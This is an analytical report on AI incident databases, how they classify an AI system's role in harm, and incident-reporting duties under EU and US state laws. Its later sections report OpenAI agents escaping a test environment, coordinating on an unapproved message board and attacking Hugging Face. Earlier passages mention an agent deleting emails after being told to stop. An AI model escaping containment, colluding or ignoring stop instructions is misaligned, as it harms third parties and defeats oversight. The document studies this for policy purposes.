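A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the injury. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't. A wrong chatbot answer that nobody relied on doesn't qualify either. Editors also reject events whose only connection with AI is the involvement of an AI company.

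The AIAAIC Repository has a wider scope, covering controversies as well as incidents. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, point out that it includes smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre and industrial waste from a Microsoft one. Neither resulted from anything an AI system did. Their inclusion may therefore be deliberate, but an analyst would have to remove them before counting harms caused by AI systems.

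The OECD's monitor selects events automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups that mention AI, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where harm could plausibly occur. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes the summary and fills in the fields from three articles, favouring highly ranked outlets. The models named in the overview date from 2024 and early 2025, so some details have probably changed.

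The pipeline adds articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. One entry is dated 2 December 2026 but concerns the $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic agreed to in 2025 with authors whose books it had used without permission.

Automatic selection produces a much larger database. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards on 2 December 2026. The newest incident number in the AI Incident Database (AIID) in mid-November was 1828, but the database holds somewhat fewer incidents because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates. Agarwal and Nene report that AIAAIC had 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, when the AIID had 759 incidents. AIAAIC has probably grown a good deal since.

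The OECD's total is also somewhat unstable. It was about 17,629 when the newest entry was from 14 September 2026, and about 17,048 when the newest was from 16 September. The OECD may have merged or reclassified entries in between.

Many OECD entries also describe no event that harmed anyone. Of the 17 entries at the top of the list on 2 December, nine were hazards, and seven of those were warnings or forecasts from ministers, regulators, a central bank and well-known individuals. One reports that Elon Musk warned in interviews that AI could wipe out humanity. Its harm type is "Physical (death)", so someone who searched the monitor for deaths would find it listed with entries about actual deaths.

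### What news coverage selects for

An event usually has to interest a journalist or end up in court to reach one of these databases, and the account has to mention AI. Deepfakes easily meet both conditions because the use of AI is the story. The invented warehouse cart incident and the tumour that a program missed would not meet either condition.

The selection is obvious in the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026, which *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts into themes. Scams and impersonation account for 27 and political influence for 25. AI errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal documents account for 19, and all physical systems, including robotaxis, delivery robots and surgical navigation, account for 18. The similarity of the last two counts does not mean that errors in documents injure as many people as physical systems do.

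One of the 18 is about the TruDi sinus surgery system. In the title of its record, the AIID describes the system as AI-enabled and reports that it allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke. For a reader who wants to know about the machine, this is much better than a US device report. But the record appeared three years after the May 2023 operation, and most device injuries never get press coverage.

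Coverage also depends on who looks for incidents and where. In *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, McGregor (2021) warned that people submitting to the AIID came largely from English-speaking countries and that many early reports came from people at partner organisations, which helped to put Google, Facebook and Amazon among the companies with the most incidents. The database has since become more international, but unevenly. At least 15 of the 148 records from mid-2026 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed some manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. His search preserved incidents that international news had ignored, but it also made a very small country look like a centre of AI misuse. He says explicitly that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurred.

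Each record adds one to the total, however much harm it covers. One record describes a robotaxi that drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept away. Another covers a federal inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. A third describes a romance scam in Taiwan that used voice-changing software and allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people.

### Fields for the AI's role

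Basic database fields record who built a system, who used it and who was harmed. Researchers have applied separate taxonomies to the same incidents to record what the system did.

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has the strictest test of whether an AI contributed to a harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires a clear chain of events from the AI's behaviour to the harm. It isn't enough that the AI was part of a larger system that caused the harm. If a mechanic fits a robotaxi's brakes badly and they fail while the AI is driving, the resulting crash would not count as AI harm unless the driving software also did something that led to it.

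Annotators using the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* taxonomy answer yes, no or maybe to whether "the technology" can be "directly and clearly linked to the adverse outcome". The taxonomy defines "yes" more loosely than Hoffmann and Frase's framework does. Under the taxonomy, the harm *may* not have occurred if the technology had acted differently, whereas under the framework it *would* not have occurred. Two careful annotators could therefore give different answers depending on which definition they used. Other fields cover the number of deaths, how independently the system operated, and whether somebody built or deployed it to do harm.

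The stricter definition lowers the totals substantially, and more in some sectors than in others. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* compare all the incidents that CSET annotated with those that meet its full definition of AI harm, which also requires an identifiable victim and a system that counts as AI. Transport incidents fall from 28 to 21, while health and social work incidents fall from 15 to 7. Transport therefore has about twice as many incidents as health and social work among all those annotated, but three times as many among those that meet the full definition.

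The first edition of CSET's taxonomy also had a field for the type of failure inside the system. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, annotators could choose "specification" (the system did something its designers or operators didn't really want), "robustness" (it couldn't cope with its surroundings or inputs) or "assurance" (nobody could adequately monitor or control it). They answered "unknown" for 22 of the 100 incidents they classified, and many of their other answers may have been guesses, because news stories rarely explain a technical failure. The second edition has no such field, so it records whether the AI contributed but not how.

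**MIT.** The MIT AI Risk Repository has three causal fields, each with an "other" category for unclear cases. The entity is the main cause, human or AI. The intent is whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing some goal. The timing is before or after deployment. A language model has applied them to the AIID, and the AI Incident Database's *MIT* gives the results for 988 incidents:

| Field | Most common code | Next | Other |
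|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI: 699 | Human: 281 | 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional: 560 | Intentional: 416 | 12 |
| Timing | After deployment: 958 | Before deployment: 22 | 8 |

The definition of "AI" as the main cause includes generating harmful content, so a fake video can get that code even if a criminal asked for it and sent it to the victim. The 71% of incidents coded "AI" therefore should not all be attributed to AI systems acting by themselves. In total, 416 incidents are intentional, and only 281 have a human as the main cause. Even if all 281 were intentional, at least 127 incidents must be coded both "AI" and "intentional". Many of these are presumably deepfakes and scams.

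The entity field allows only one main cause, which is also the weakness of the "critical reason" in crash investigations. The timing field fails because the database mostly includes harms that have already happened in the world, so nearly every incident gets the same answer. MIT's researchers designed the categories to sort risks described in research papers, where the timing distinction is more useful.

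The OECD's monitor takes its fields from the common reporting framework that the OECD published in 2025, including the industry, the people affected, the type of harm and the system's task. The OECD's definition of an incident covers the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. This is much broader than CSET's, which requires a direct link. The codes displayed with an entry don't show whether the link was direct or how good the evidence for it is. If that information exists, it is in a short explanation that a language model writes to justify the label.

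The breadth of the OECD's definition of an incident matters most for legal claims. Agarwal and Nene doubted that it would cover a copyright lawsuit over training data, but in December 2026 the OECD's monitor labelled a Dutch company's lawsuit of this kind against OpenAI as an incident.

Agarwal and Nene's schema has 30 fields, four of which hold details from the submitter that are kept hidden. It adds the incident's cause, its severity and the software version, which they found in neither the AIID nor AIAAIC. The version would have been valuable in the regulators' pneumonia example, where one update introduced the fault. They also propose codes for the cause of failure in telecoms and energy networks: AI misconfiguration, predictive maintenance error, security vulnerability and "human-related AI errors", which covers design flaws and poor oversight. The schema doesn't separate known causes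 from suspected ones, although a volunteer working from a newspaper will usually only suspect the cause.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell and colleagues, 2025) deals with systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. It separates factors in the system, such as its training, from the context, such as hidden instructions on a web page, and from errors in the agent's reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. The distinction is useful because each kind of cause calls for a different repair, but applying it takes evidence that outsiders rarely have. In one AIID record, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director at Meta although she had told it to stop. Only the agent's logs could show whether it had no dependable stop function, lost her instruction among thousands of emails, or misread what she wanted.

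### One death under several schemes

In mid-2026 the AIID added Incident 1535, the suicide of a web developer in Montreal in July 2025. Its title contains the allegation that OpenAI failed to intervene in ChatGPT conversations that preceded the death. A coder who had only that allegation could reasonably answer most of the questions in more than one way.

| Scheme | Question | One defensible answer | Another |
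|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Was an AI system implicated? | Yes, through an omission | No, if the death would have happened without ChatGPT |
| CSET | Is there a direct link to the system's behaviour? | Maybe | Yes, if a different response could have prevented the death |
| CSET | How independently did the system operate? | Fully, since nobody was supervising its replies | Not independently, since it gave information to a person who decided what to do |
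| MIT | Was the main cause human or AI? | AI | Human |
| MIT | Before or after deployment? | After | Before, if the fault was in the design |
| MIT | Which type of risk? | Overreliance and unsafe use | Exposure to toxic content, or lack of capability |
| OECD | Incident or hazard? | Incident | None |
| Agarwal and Nene | What was the cause of failure? | Human-related AI error | No suitable code |

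Some of the disagreement comes from how the allegation is worded. The title attributes the failure to intervene to OpenAI, a company, which suggests "human" as the main cause. If the editor had described the same facts by writing that ChatGPT failed to respond to signs of danger, most coders would probably choose "AI".

A harder problem is deciding what to compare the event with. Suppose a person would have died even if a chatbot had never existed, but would have lived if the chatbot had alerted somebody. The chatbot made no difference compared with a world without it, but it was decisive compared with a world where it behaved better. Atherton and McGregor's guide contains both versions of the test. The test in its short checklist is whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, while the test in a later passage is whether it would have happened without the system's action,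 output or omission. CSET's field is about what would have happened if the technology had acted differently. For a car that swerves into a wall, the tests nearly always agree. They give different answers for any system that was supposed to notice something and didn't, including the program that missed the tumour.

The OECD's label is the easiest to assign, because someone died and "directly or indirectly" covers almost any connection, but it is the least informative about ChatGPT's part. The codes that would best describe the death, such as CSET's count of lives lost, don't depend on the AI.

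A coder could settle some of the answers with better evidence about how long the person had been using ChatGPT, what it replied when the conversation became dangerous, whether it suggested getting help, and whether its replies changed as the conversations grew longer. Court proceedings can reveal the full conversations, but usually long after the databases have recorded the allegation, so until then the coder has one side's account. The OECD's monitor also treats such claims as incidents. It recorded a lawsuit by US parents over Google's Gemini in schools as harm that had occurred, before any ruling. The AIID is more careful and puts "allegedly" or "reportedly" in its titles, but an analyst who counts codes won't see those words.

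### Incidents that resist coding

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, AIID editors Paeth, Atherton and colleagues describe their hardest cases, starting with incidents that are difficult to date. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm became part of the process. It is just as hard to say when the harm ended, since some families went deeply into debt and some children went into foster care. The editors could have recorded this as one incident or thousands.

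A chatbot with millions of users can make the same mistake thousands of times, and nobody will write a separate record for each one. The AI Incident Database (AIID) therefore has a category for "variants", which are incidents that involve the same system as a known incident and have similar causes and harms. This category can be hard to apply to car crashes, because the reports often lack the technical details that would show whether two crashes had the same cause.

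Other incidents have no identifiable individual victim. According to one record, YouTube's recommendations disproportionately showed videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result of the US election. It is debatable whether any one viewer was harmed, and the possible damage is to society. The AIID includes such cases, but CSET's separate annotation of intangible harm is difficult because nobody can be sure the harm occurred.

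Paeth and colleagues also argue that some facts missing from news reports cannot be obtained at all. A company may not have logged the system's inputs, or someone may have destroyed the logs. Nobody can observe whether a harm would have happened without the AI. They conclude that even compulsory reports would have gaps, and that databases should record uncertainty openly.

Annotators using the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which covered 188 incidents in the AI Incident Database when its paper was written, mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential", copy the passage they relied on, and explain their reasoning. A later coder can then upgrade a potential cause when better evidence appears. The process is slow, and the taxonomy doesn't suit incidents where the technology worked as intended, such as most deepfakes. For other incidents, the recorded evidence and reasoning give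 readers far more reason to trust the classification.

### Whether coders agree

If two people classify the same report differently, the totals depend on who did the classifying. CSET therefore has two annotators classify every incident independently, followed by a review and random quality checks. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions, examples and questions reduced the differences between annotators but didn't eliminate them, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. The paper gives no figure for how often the annotators agreed.

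The usual figure for this is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. Suppose two coders each read 100 reports and decide whether the AI contributed:

| | Second coder: contributed | Second coder: did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder: contributed** | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| **First coder: did not** | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| **Total** | 28 | 72 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 80 reports, but they would often agree even without reading them, because both say "did not" most of the time. If the first coder said "contributed" at random 32% of the time and the second 28% of the time, both would say it for 0.32 × 0.28, or about 9% of reports. Both would say "did not" for 0.68 × 0.72, or about 49%. They would therefore agree by chance on about 58% of reports.

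Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders actually achieved:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.52 is "moderate". Two coders can reach similar totals while selecting different cases. One coder finds 32 cases and the other 28, but they agree on only 20 of the 40 reports that at least one of them selected. Either coder's total might satisfy an analyst who wanted only a count, but an investigator who wanted to know which cases involved a faulty machine would get quite different lists from the two coders.

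The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently coded ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their agreement was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, measured by a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements on a scale more than small ones. With only ten incidents these figures are rough, but severity should be one of the easier things to judge from a news report, certainly easier than what caused the harm.

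### Language models as coders

The AI Incident Tracker, which publishes the MIT classifications, uses a language model to classify incidents because there are too many reports for people to read. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), an early account of the method, estimates from spot checks that the model's severity rating differed from a person's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. A few ratings differed by much more, sometimes because the original reports lacked detail or were inconsistent. Mylius also found that commentary in the articles could mislead the model, so a separate step rates severity from a structured list of harms that omits the commentary. The model writes a short justification for each code it assigns, which makes mistakes easier to trace.

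The 2026 test compared eight models' answers with those the two reviewers agreed on after discussion. Four models agreed with the reviewers on the EU risk levels less often than chance would predict. After the researchers clarified the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement with each other on all five taxonomies. Every model comfortably exceeded that level on the causal fields with the original instructions.

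This result is encouraging, but the comparison favours the models. The human baseline is how often the reviewers agreed with each other, while a model's score is how often it agreed with their final answers. Suppose two reviewers disagree on half of the answers and settle each dispute by choosing one of the two. On average, each will match 75% of the final answers. A model that matched 60% would beat the baseline of 50% and still do worse than the average reviewer. The researchers also tested the instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to revise them, and plan to hold back other incidents for later checks.

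Models can be more consistent than people. When coding the same incident repeatedly, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time, but the cheapest Claude model in the test did so only 69% of the time. Consistency removes one source of noise from a trend, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time. If it always codes deepfakes as "AI" when a person would choose "human", the error will grow as deepfakes become more common. Newer models will probably follow the definitions better, but they will still lack any facts that journalists didn't report.

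### Early warnings and misleading trends

Despite these faults, the databases cover harms that no official form does. No police report covers a lawyer who files invented quotations, and no device report covers a chatbot that encourages a delusion. The databases also have the advantage of not depending on a company to know about an event and be willing to report it. Ford, for example, learned of a fatal crash involving its own driver assistance system from a social media post.

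Public databases can also record incidents quickly. On 9 November 2026, an automated bus in Toyooka, Japan, struck a stone wall on its first day of passenger trials. By mid-November, the AI Incident Database (AIID) had a record of the crash with the city's notice attached. According to the notice, the bus detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left to avoid it and hit the wall, and nobody was hurt. This is better evidence of the machine's part in the crash than most police forms would hold. An engineer at another bus company could use it immediately, without knowing how common such crashes are.

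The AIID also keeps the full text of its sources, so researchers who develop a better taxonomy can apply it to incidents from ten years ago. This would be impossible with a form that saved only the codes. Mylius gives such recoding as one reason to use language models, since doing it by hand for thousands of reports would take too long.

The number of records in a database is an unreliable measure of harm. Booth (2026), writing in *TIME*, cites AIID figures showing that reported incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that more were reported in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. AI use grew greatly in those years, so harm probably rose too. But the increase in reports could also have come from more journalists covering AI, more people submitting articles or editors working faster.

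Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database (AIID) added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025. It added 148 from May to July 2026, an increase of 47%. The later batch includes the Kosovo search, a wrongful arrest from 2021 and an earthquake warning failure from 2023, so the increase does not measure how many more incidents happened. Counting incidents by the date they happened would help, but Our World in Data (2025) warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* that the totals for past years keep changing as editors add old cases. The latest year is likely to be the least complete, so a chart can understate a recent rise as well as exaggerate one.

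A category's share of recorded incidents can fall even as the number of incidents in it rises. The MIT AI Risk Repository finds that the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud and manipulation rose. This doesn't show that AI systems became more reliable. Suppose a database has 50 capability or robustness failures among 100 incidents one year, and 60 among 200 the next because deepfakes have multiplied. These failures have increased by a fifth, while their share has dropped from 50% to 30%. Neither the count nor the share is a rate of harm, because the databases don't record exposure.

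The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* avoids the worst of this by describing its results as patterns in media coverage, across 14 themes, which is what the data can support. Even then, the choice of measure matters. The monitor's home page says that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, so someone could cite it to argue either that the problem is growing or that it is shrinking. Mandatory reporting of the kind CSET proposes would make the counts depend less on what journalists find interesting, though only for the events that the law covers.

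## Incident reports that AI laws require

Some laws now require companies to report serious AI incidents to a regulator, even if the press hasn't covered them. These laws apply only to AI systems, so the form doesn't have to establish that one was present. The hard part is deciding how strong the link between the system and the harm must be before a company has to report.

In July 2025, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own.

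### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. A provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, and the safety components of products such as lifts and machinery.

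A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the harms in the table. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets out the deadlines, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of the serious incident.

| Outcome | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Someone dies | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
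| A serious incident that also harms people's collective interests in several countries | 2 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider may have to report sooner. Under *Article 73*, it must normally report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. If the facts are still unclear, the provider can file an incomplete report first.

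Under this definition, an event is a serious incident only if the system led to the harm, so a provider that denies the link can argue that it never became aware of one and that the 15-day reporting period never began.

An organisation that uses the system, called a deployer, must tell the provider and the authorities about any serious incident it identifies. The Commission's draft gives it 24 hours to do so. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

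The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Latvia's central bank gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for products and their safety components. Article 73 may formally keep its old date, but it has little to apply to until the high-risk rules take effect, so providers will probably file few or no reports under it before December 2027.

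The guidance is also unfinished. In December 2025, the Commission said it would develop guidelines on incident reporting in 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

### How far "indirectly" reaches

"Directly or indirectly" has a stricter meaning in the Commission's draft than in the OECD's monitor. Under the draft, an incident or malfunction counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it.

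The draft's examples of indirect causes are still fairly broad. In one, software misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the reading, and the patient is harmed. In another, a credit scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable and the lender refuses them a loan. A person makes the final decision in both cases, so a crash investigator looking for the last failure would probably record only that person.

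Other parts of the draft narrow this considerably. A single refused loan would not need a report, because the draft limits the fundamental rights category to significant, large-scale interference. The misread image would normally not need an Article 73 report either. If the software is a medical device, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, and the injury is reported under the separate rules for devices. Article 73 does not apply to AI built into cars and aircraft. Operators of power and water networks already report disruptions under other EU laws, so many of their systems need Article 73 reports only for rights violations. Reports under Article 73 will therefore cover a much smaller share of the physical harm done by AI than its definition suggests.

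The draft also excludes incidents caused by "wrong, unexpected use" or unexpected errors by users, but it includes misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. This could lead to disputes like those over the home heart monitors, whose maker classed several missed heart attacks as errors of use.

The draft also leaves unclear whether the fall in the invented warehouse example would count as an incident, even if the cart is a high-risk system. The worker's broken wrist probably qualifies as serious harm, since the draft includes temporary impairment of a body structure, and she would not have fallen if the cart had kept to its usual aisle. But the draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and the cart changed its route as its makers had programmed it to. The draft lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an example but doesn't make clear whose expectations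 count. If the maker heard about the fall, it could argue either way.

### The draft European form

The form that goes with the guidance, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has five parts.

| Part | Fields |
|---|---|
| Administration | Authority and reference number; dates of the report, the incident, its detection and the provider's awareness that it was reportable; type of report and date of the next one; kind of harm; details of the provider and submitter; reports already made under other laws |
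| AI system | EU registration number; name; description and intended purpose; model; catalogue, serial and batch numbers; software and firmware versions |
| Incident | Narrative; estimated number of users affected; whether the operator was a professional; remedial action; contact details of the first person to report |
| Provider's analysis | Preliminary findings; action taken; further investigations planned; root causes, or the reasons why the incident was not reportable; whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment |
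| General comments | Free text, then a disclaimer and a declaration that the information is correct |

The form identifies the system well. In the device regulators' example, the software version would have been enough to connect the missed pneumonia with the update that caused it. The separate dates for the incident, its detection and the provider's awareness are also useful, because an analyst could distinguish a provider that learned of an incident late from one that knew and waited to report it.

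The form records what the system did only in free text. The instructions for the narrative cover what went wrong with the system, the effects and the "likely causality". The form has no code for whether the system was running, how much it did without a person, or how sure the provider is that it contributed. The codes for the kind of incident describe only the harm, such as death or harm to property. The guidance lists misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents, and the Commission could have turned these into codes. Without them, an analyst would have to read every narrative about a death to count how many deaths followed a misclassification.

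The "estimated number of users affected" field is ambiguous. If a recruitment system wrongly rejects 5,000 applicants at one company, a provider could enter 1, for the company that uses the system, or 5,000, for the people it harmed. Fields such as the batch number and the "manufacturer awareness date" seem to come from a form for physical devices, and mean little for software that runs on a provider's servers.

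A provider that files early and later decides that the incident did not qualify can mark its report "Final (Non-reportable incident)", and has to explain why. This gives the authority a record of cases in which companies decided that their own incidents were not reportable, and it could check a sample of them. But a provider that decides this before filing anything leaves no such record. Filing does not commit a provider to an admission, because under the disclaimer a report is not a conclusion that the system failed, or that it caused or contributed to the incident.

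The rules on evidence may help more than any field on the form. Before telling the authority, a provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples include software updates, changes to log files and overwritten training data. A rule like this would have protected the cart's log from being overwritten if somebody had recognised the incident in time.

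### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, these developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

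Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Two require a death or injury, either after a theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or after a loss of control over the model. The third requires that a "catastrophic risk" has come about, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. This excludes harm that a model caused in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute", according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). Usually only the developer has the evidence to judge whether the model contributed materially.

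The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The state's form is much shorter than the European one. The legal database Counsel Stack reproduces the four items that the state must collect: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. The last item is useful because companies often run more capable models internally than they sell. The list omits the model's name and version, the number of people harmed, and how the model contributed. These items are a minimum, so the state's portal may have more fields.

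Members of the public can use the same portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Large developers also use it to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. An analyst will need to separate these summaries, which cover events that might happen, from the incident reports.

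No public count of the reports from 2026 exists yet. CalMatters (2025) reports that people cannot obtain them through public records requests, and even the copies for legislators and the governor may have trade secrets removed. California has until 1 January 2027 to start publishing annual anonymised reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Without company and model names, these reports may show how many incidents there were but not whether several came from the same model.

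New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). New York set a shorter deadline of 72 hours, and its law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The shared definition should make reports from the three states easier to compare, but a case that falls outside one law will usually fall outside all three.

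### What the laws leave out

Before any of these state laws passed, CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) warned that separate state or sector rules would probably produce data too inconsistent to combine. A follow-up from CSET proposes a standard set of components for mandatory reports. The table compares these components with the two sets of fields.

| CSET's component | Draft Article 73 form | SB 53's required items |
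|---|---|---|
| Type of incident | Codes for the harm, none for the system's behaviour | Reasons the incident qualifies |
| Nature and severity of harm | Nature has codes; severity goes in the narrative | Short statement only |
| Technical data | Software and firmware versions | None |
| People and organisations affected | Estimated number of users | None |
| Context and circumstances | Intended purpose, type of operator, narrative | Internal use, short statement |

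The European form covers most of CSET's list, at least in free text, while California's minimum relies almost entirely on one short statement. But CSET's components are deliberately broad, so a regulator could satisfy each one with a single vague field. "Technical data", for example, could mean a version number or a complete log of what the system did.

CSET's proposed investigating agency would look for facts that aren't clear when a company files its report. Article 73 instead leaves the first investigation to the provider, although the authorities can step in. SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire outside auditors, though Mission Local notes that an earlier bill would have. Dixon and Frase also suggested collecting some data automatically. Neither form provides for this, though an AI company's own logs are probably the best evidence.

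### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous agent. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to know that something was wrong, but these AI laws did not require it to report, and at first it could not have named the system involved. It could have reported through California's portal as a member of the public. Any mandatory report had to come from OpenAI, because it both developed and ran the agents.

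Article 73 of the EU AI Act would not have required a report of the break-in even if it had been in force, because it covers high-risk systems on the EU market. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. California said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

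Only the fourth kind of critical safety incident could have applied, since nobody was hurt. In Arnold and Llerena's analysis, the agents may have deceived OpenAI or may just have used every means available to finish the task, and the public accounts did not show whether they tried to hide what they did. The hardest condition to establish is that the event materially increased catastrophic risk, because the damage was so far from mass casualties. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion as covering only tests meant to produce the deceptive behaviour itself, which fits the wording better. On that reading, the exclusion would not cover OpenAI's test, because it was testing hacking skills in a closed environment, not whether its agents would attack a real company.

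Article 55 of the EU AI Act fits this case better. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable but that future ones may not be. They note that OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that other lawyers dispute whether the Act covers this case.

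Article 55 also has its own form, which the Commission published on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The form is based on Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that OpenAI has signed. Under Commitment 9, signatories agree to report the model involved, the harm, the chain of events and a root cause analysis.

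None of these forms has an obvious field for the number of agents. In California, that number would go in the short statement, and in the European reports it would go in the narrative or the chain of events. The "Number of users affected" field on the Article 73 form refers to people. A single model name would cover every copy of the model that took part.

Early accounts suggested that one or two agents attacked Hugging Face, but about 700 did so over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved. OpenAI might have treated one attacker out of 1,200 as a freak event, but 700 is well over half, so the behaviour looks much more like a general tendency of the model in that setting. The agents also influenced one another, so they are not 700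 independent trials. A form would need to record both the number of agents involved and how they coordinated.

The figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for the investigation. A report due 15 days after OpenAI's announcement would have arrived by 5 August, three weeks before METR's, and might have contained the wrong number. The European form has a code for follow-up reports, which could correct the number, but SB 53's four items include nothing similar.

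An analyst could count this as one incident or many, because there was one main victim, several hundred attackers and a much longer period of unapproved communication. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gives 7 to 13 July as the period that OpenAI defined as in scope, while Redwood Research's (2026) investigation of the same title lists 26 June to 13 July. On a mandatory form, the company would choose this period itself. One report with a count of agents seems best. Filing 700 reports would make a single coordinated attack look like hundreds of separate incidents, while one report with no count would give it the same weight as a single agent's mistake.

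The investigation was possible only because OpenAI gave outside investigators access. OpenAI could redact the findings, but the investigators state that, apart from the redactions they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. In six days, they learned far more about the machine's part in this incident than any of the forms would have required.

### The dispute over the causal threshold

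The main objection to these laws is that they let the company with the most to lose decide whether its AI played a reportable part in the harm. A provider can conclude that a user made an unexpected error, that the harm would have happened anyway, or that its model did not materially contribute. If it files nothing, the regulator may never learn that there was a decision to check. Under NHTSA's General Order, by contrast, a company must report a qualifying crash even if it has not verified what happened.

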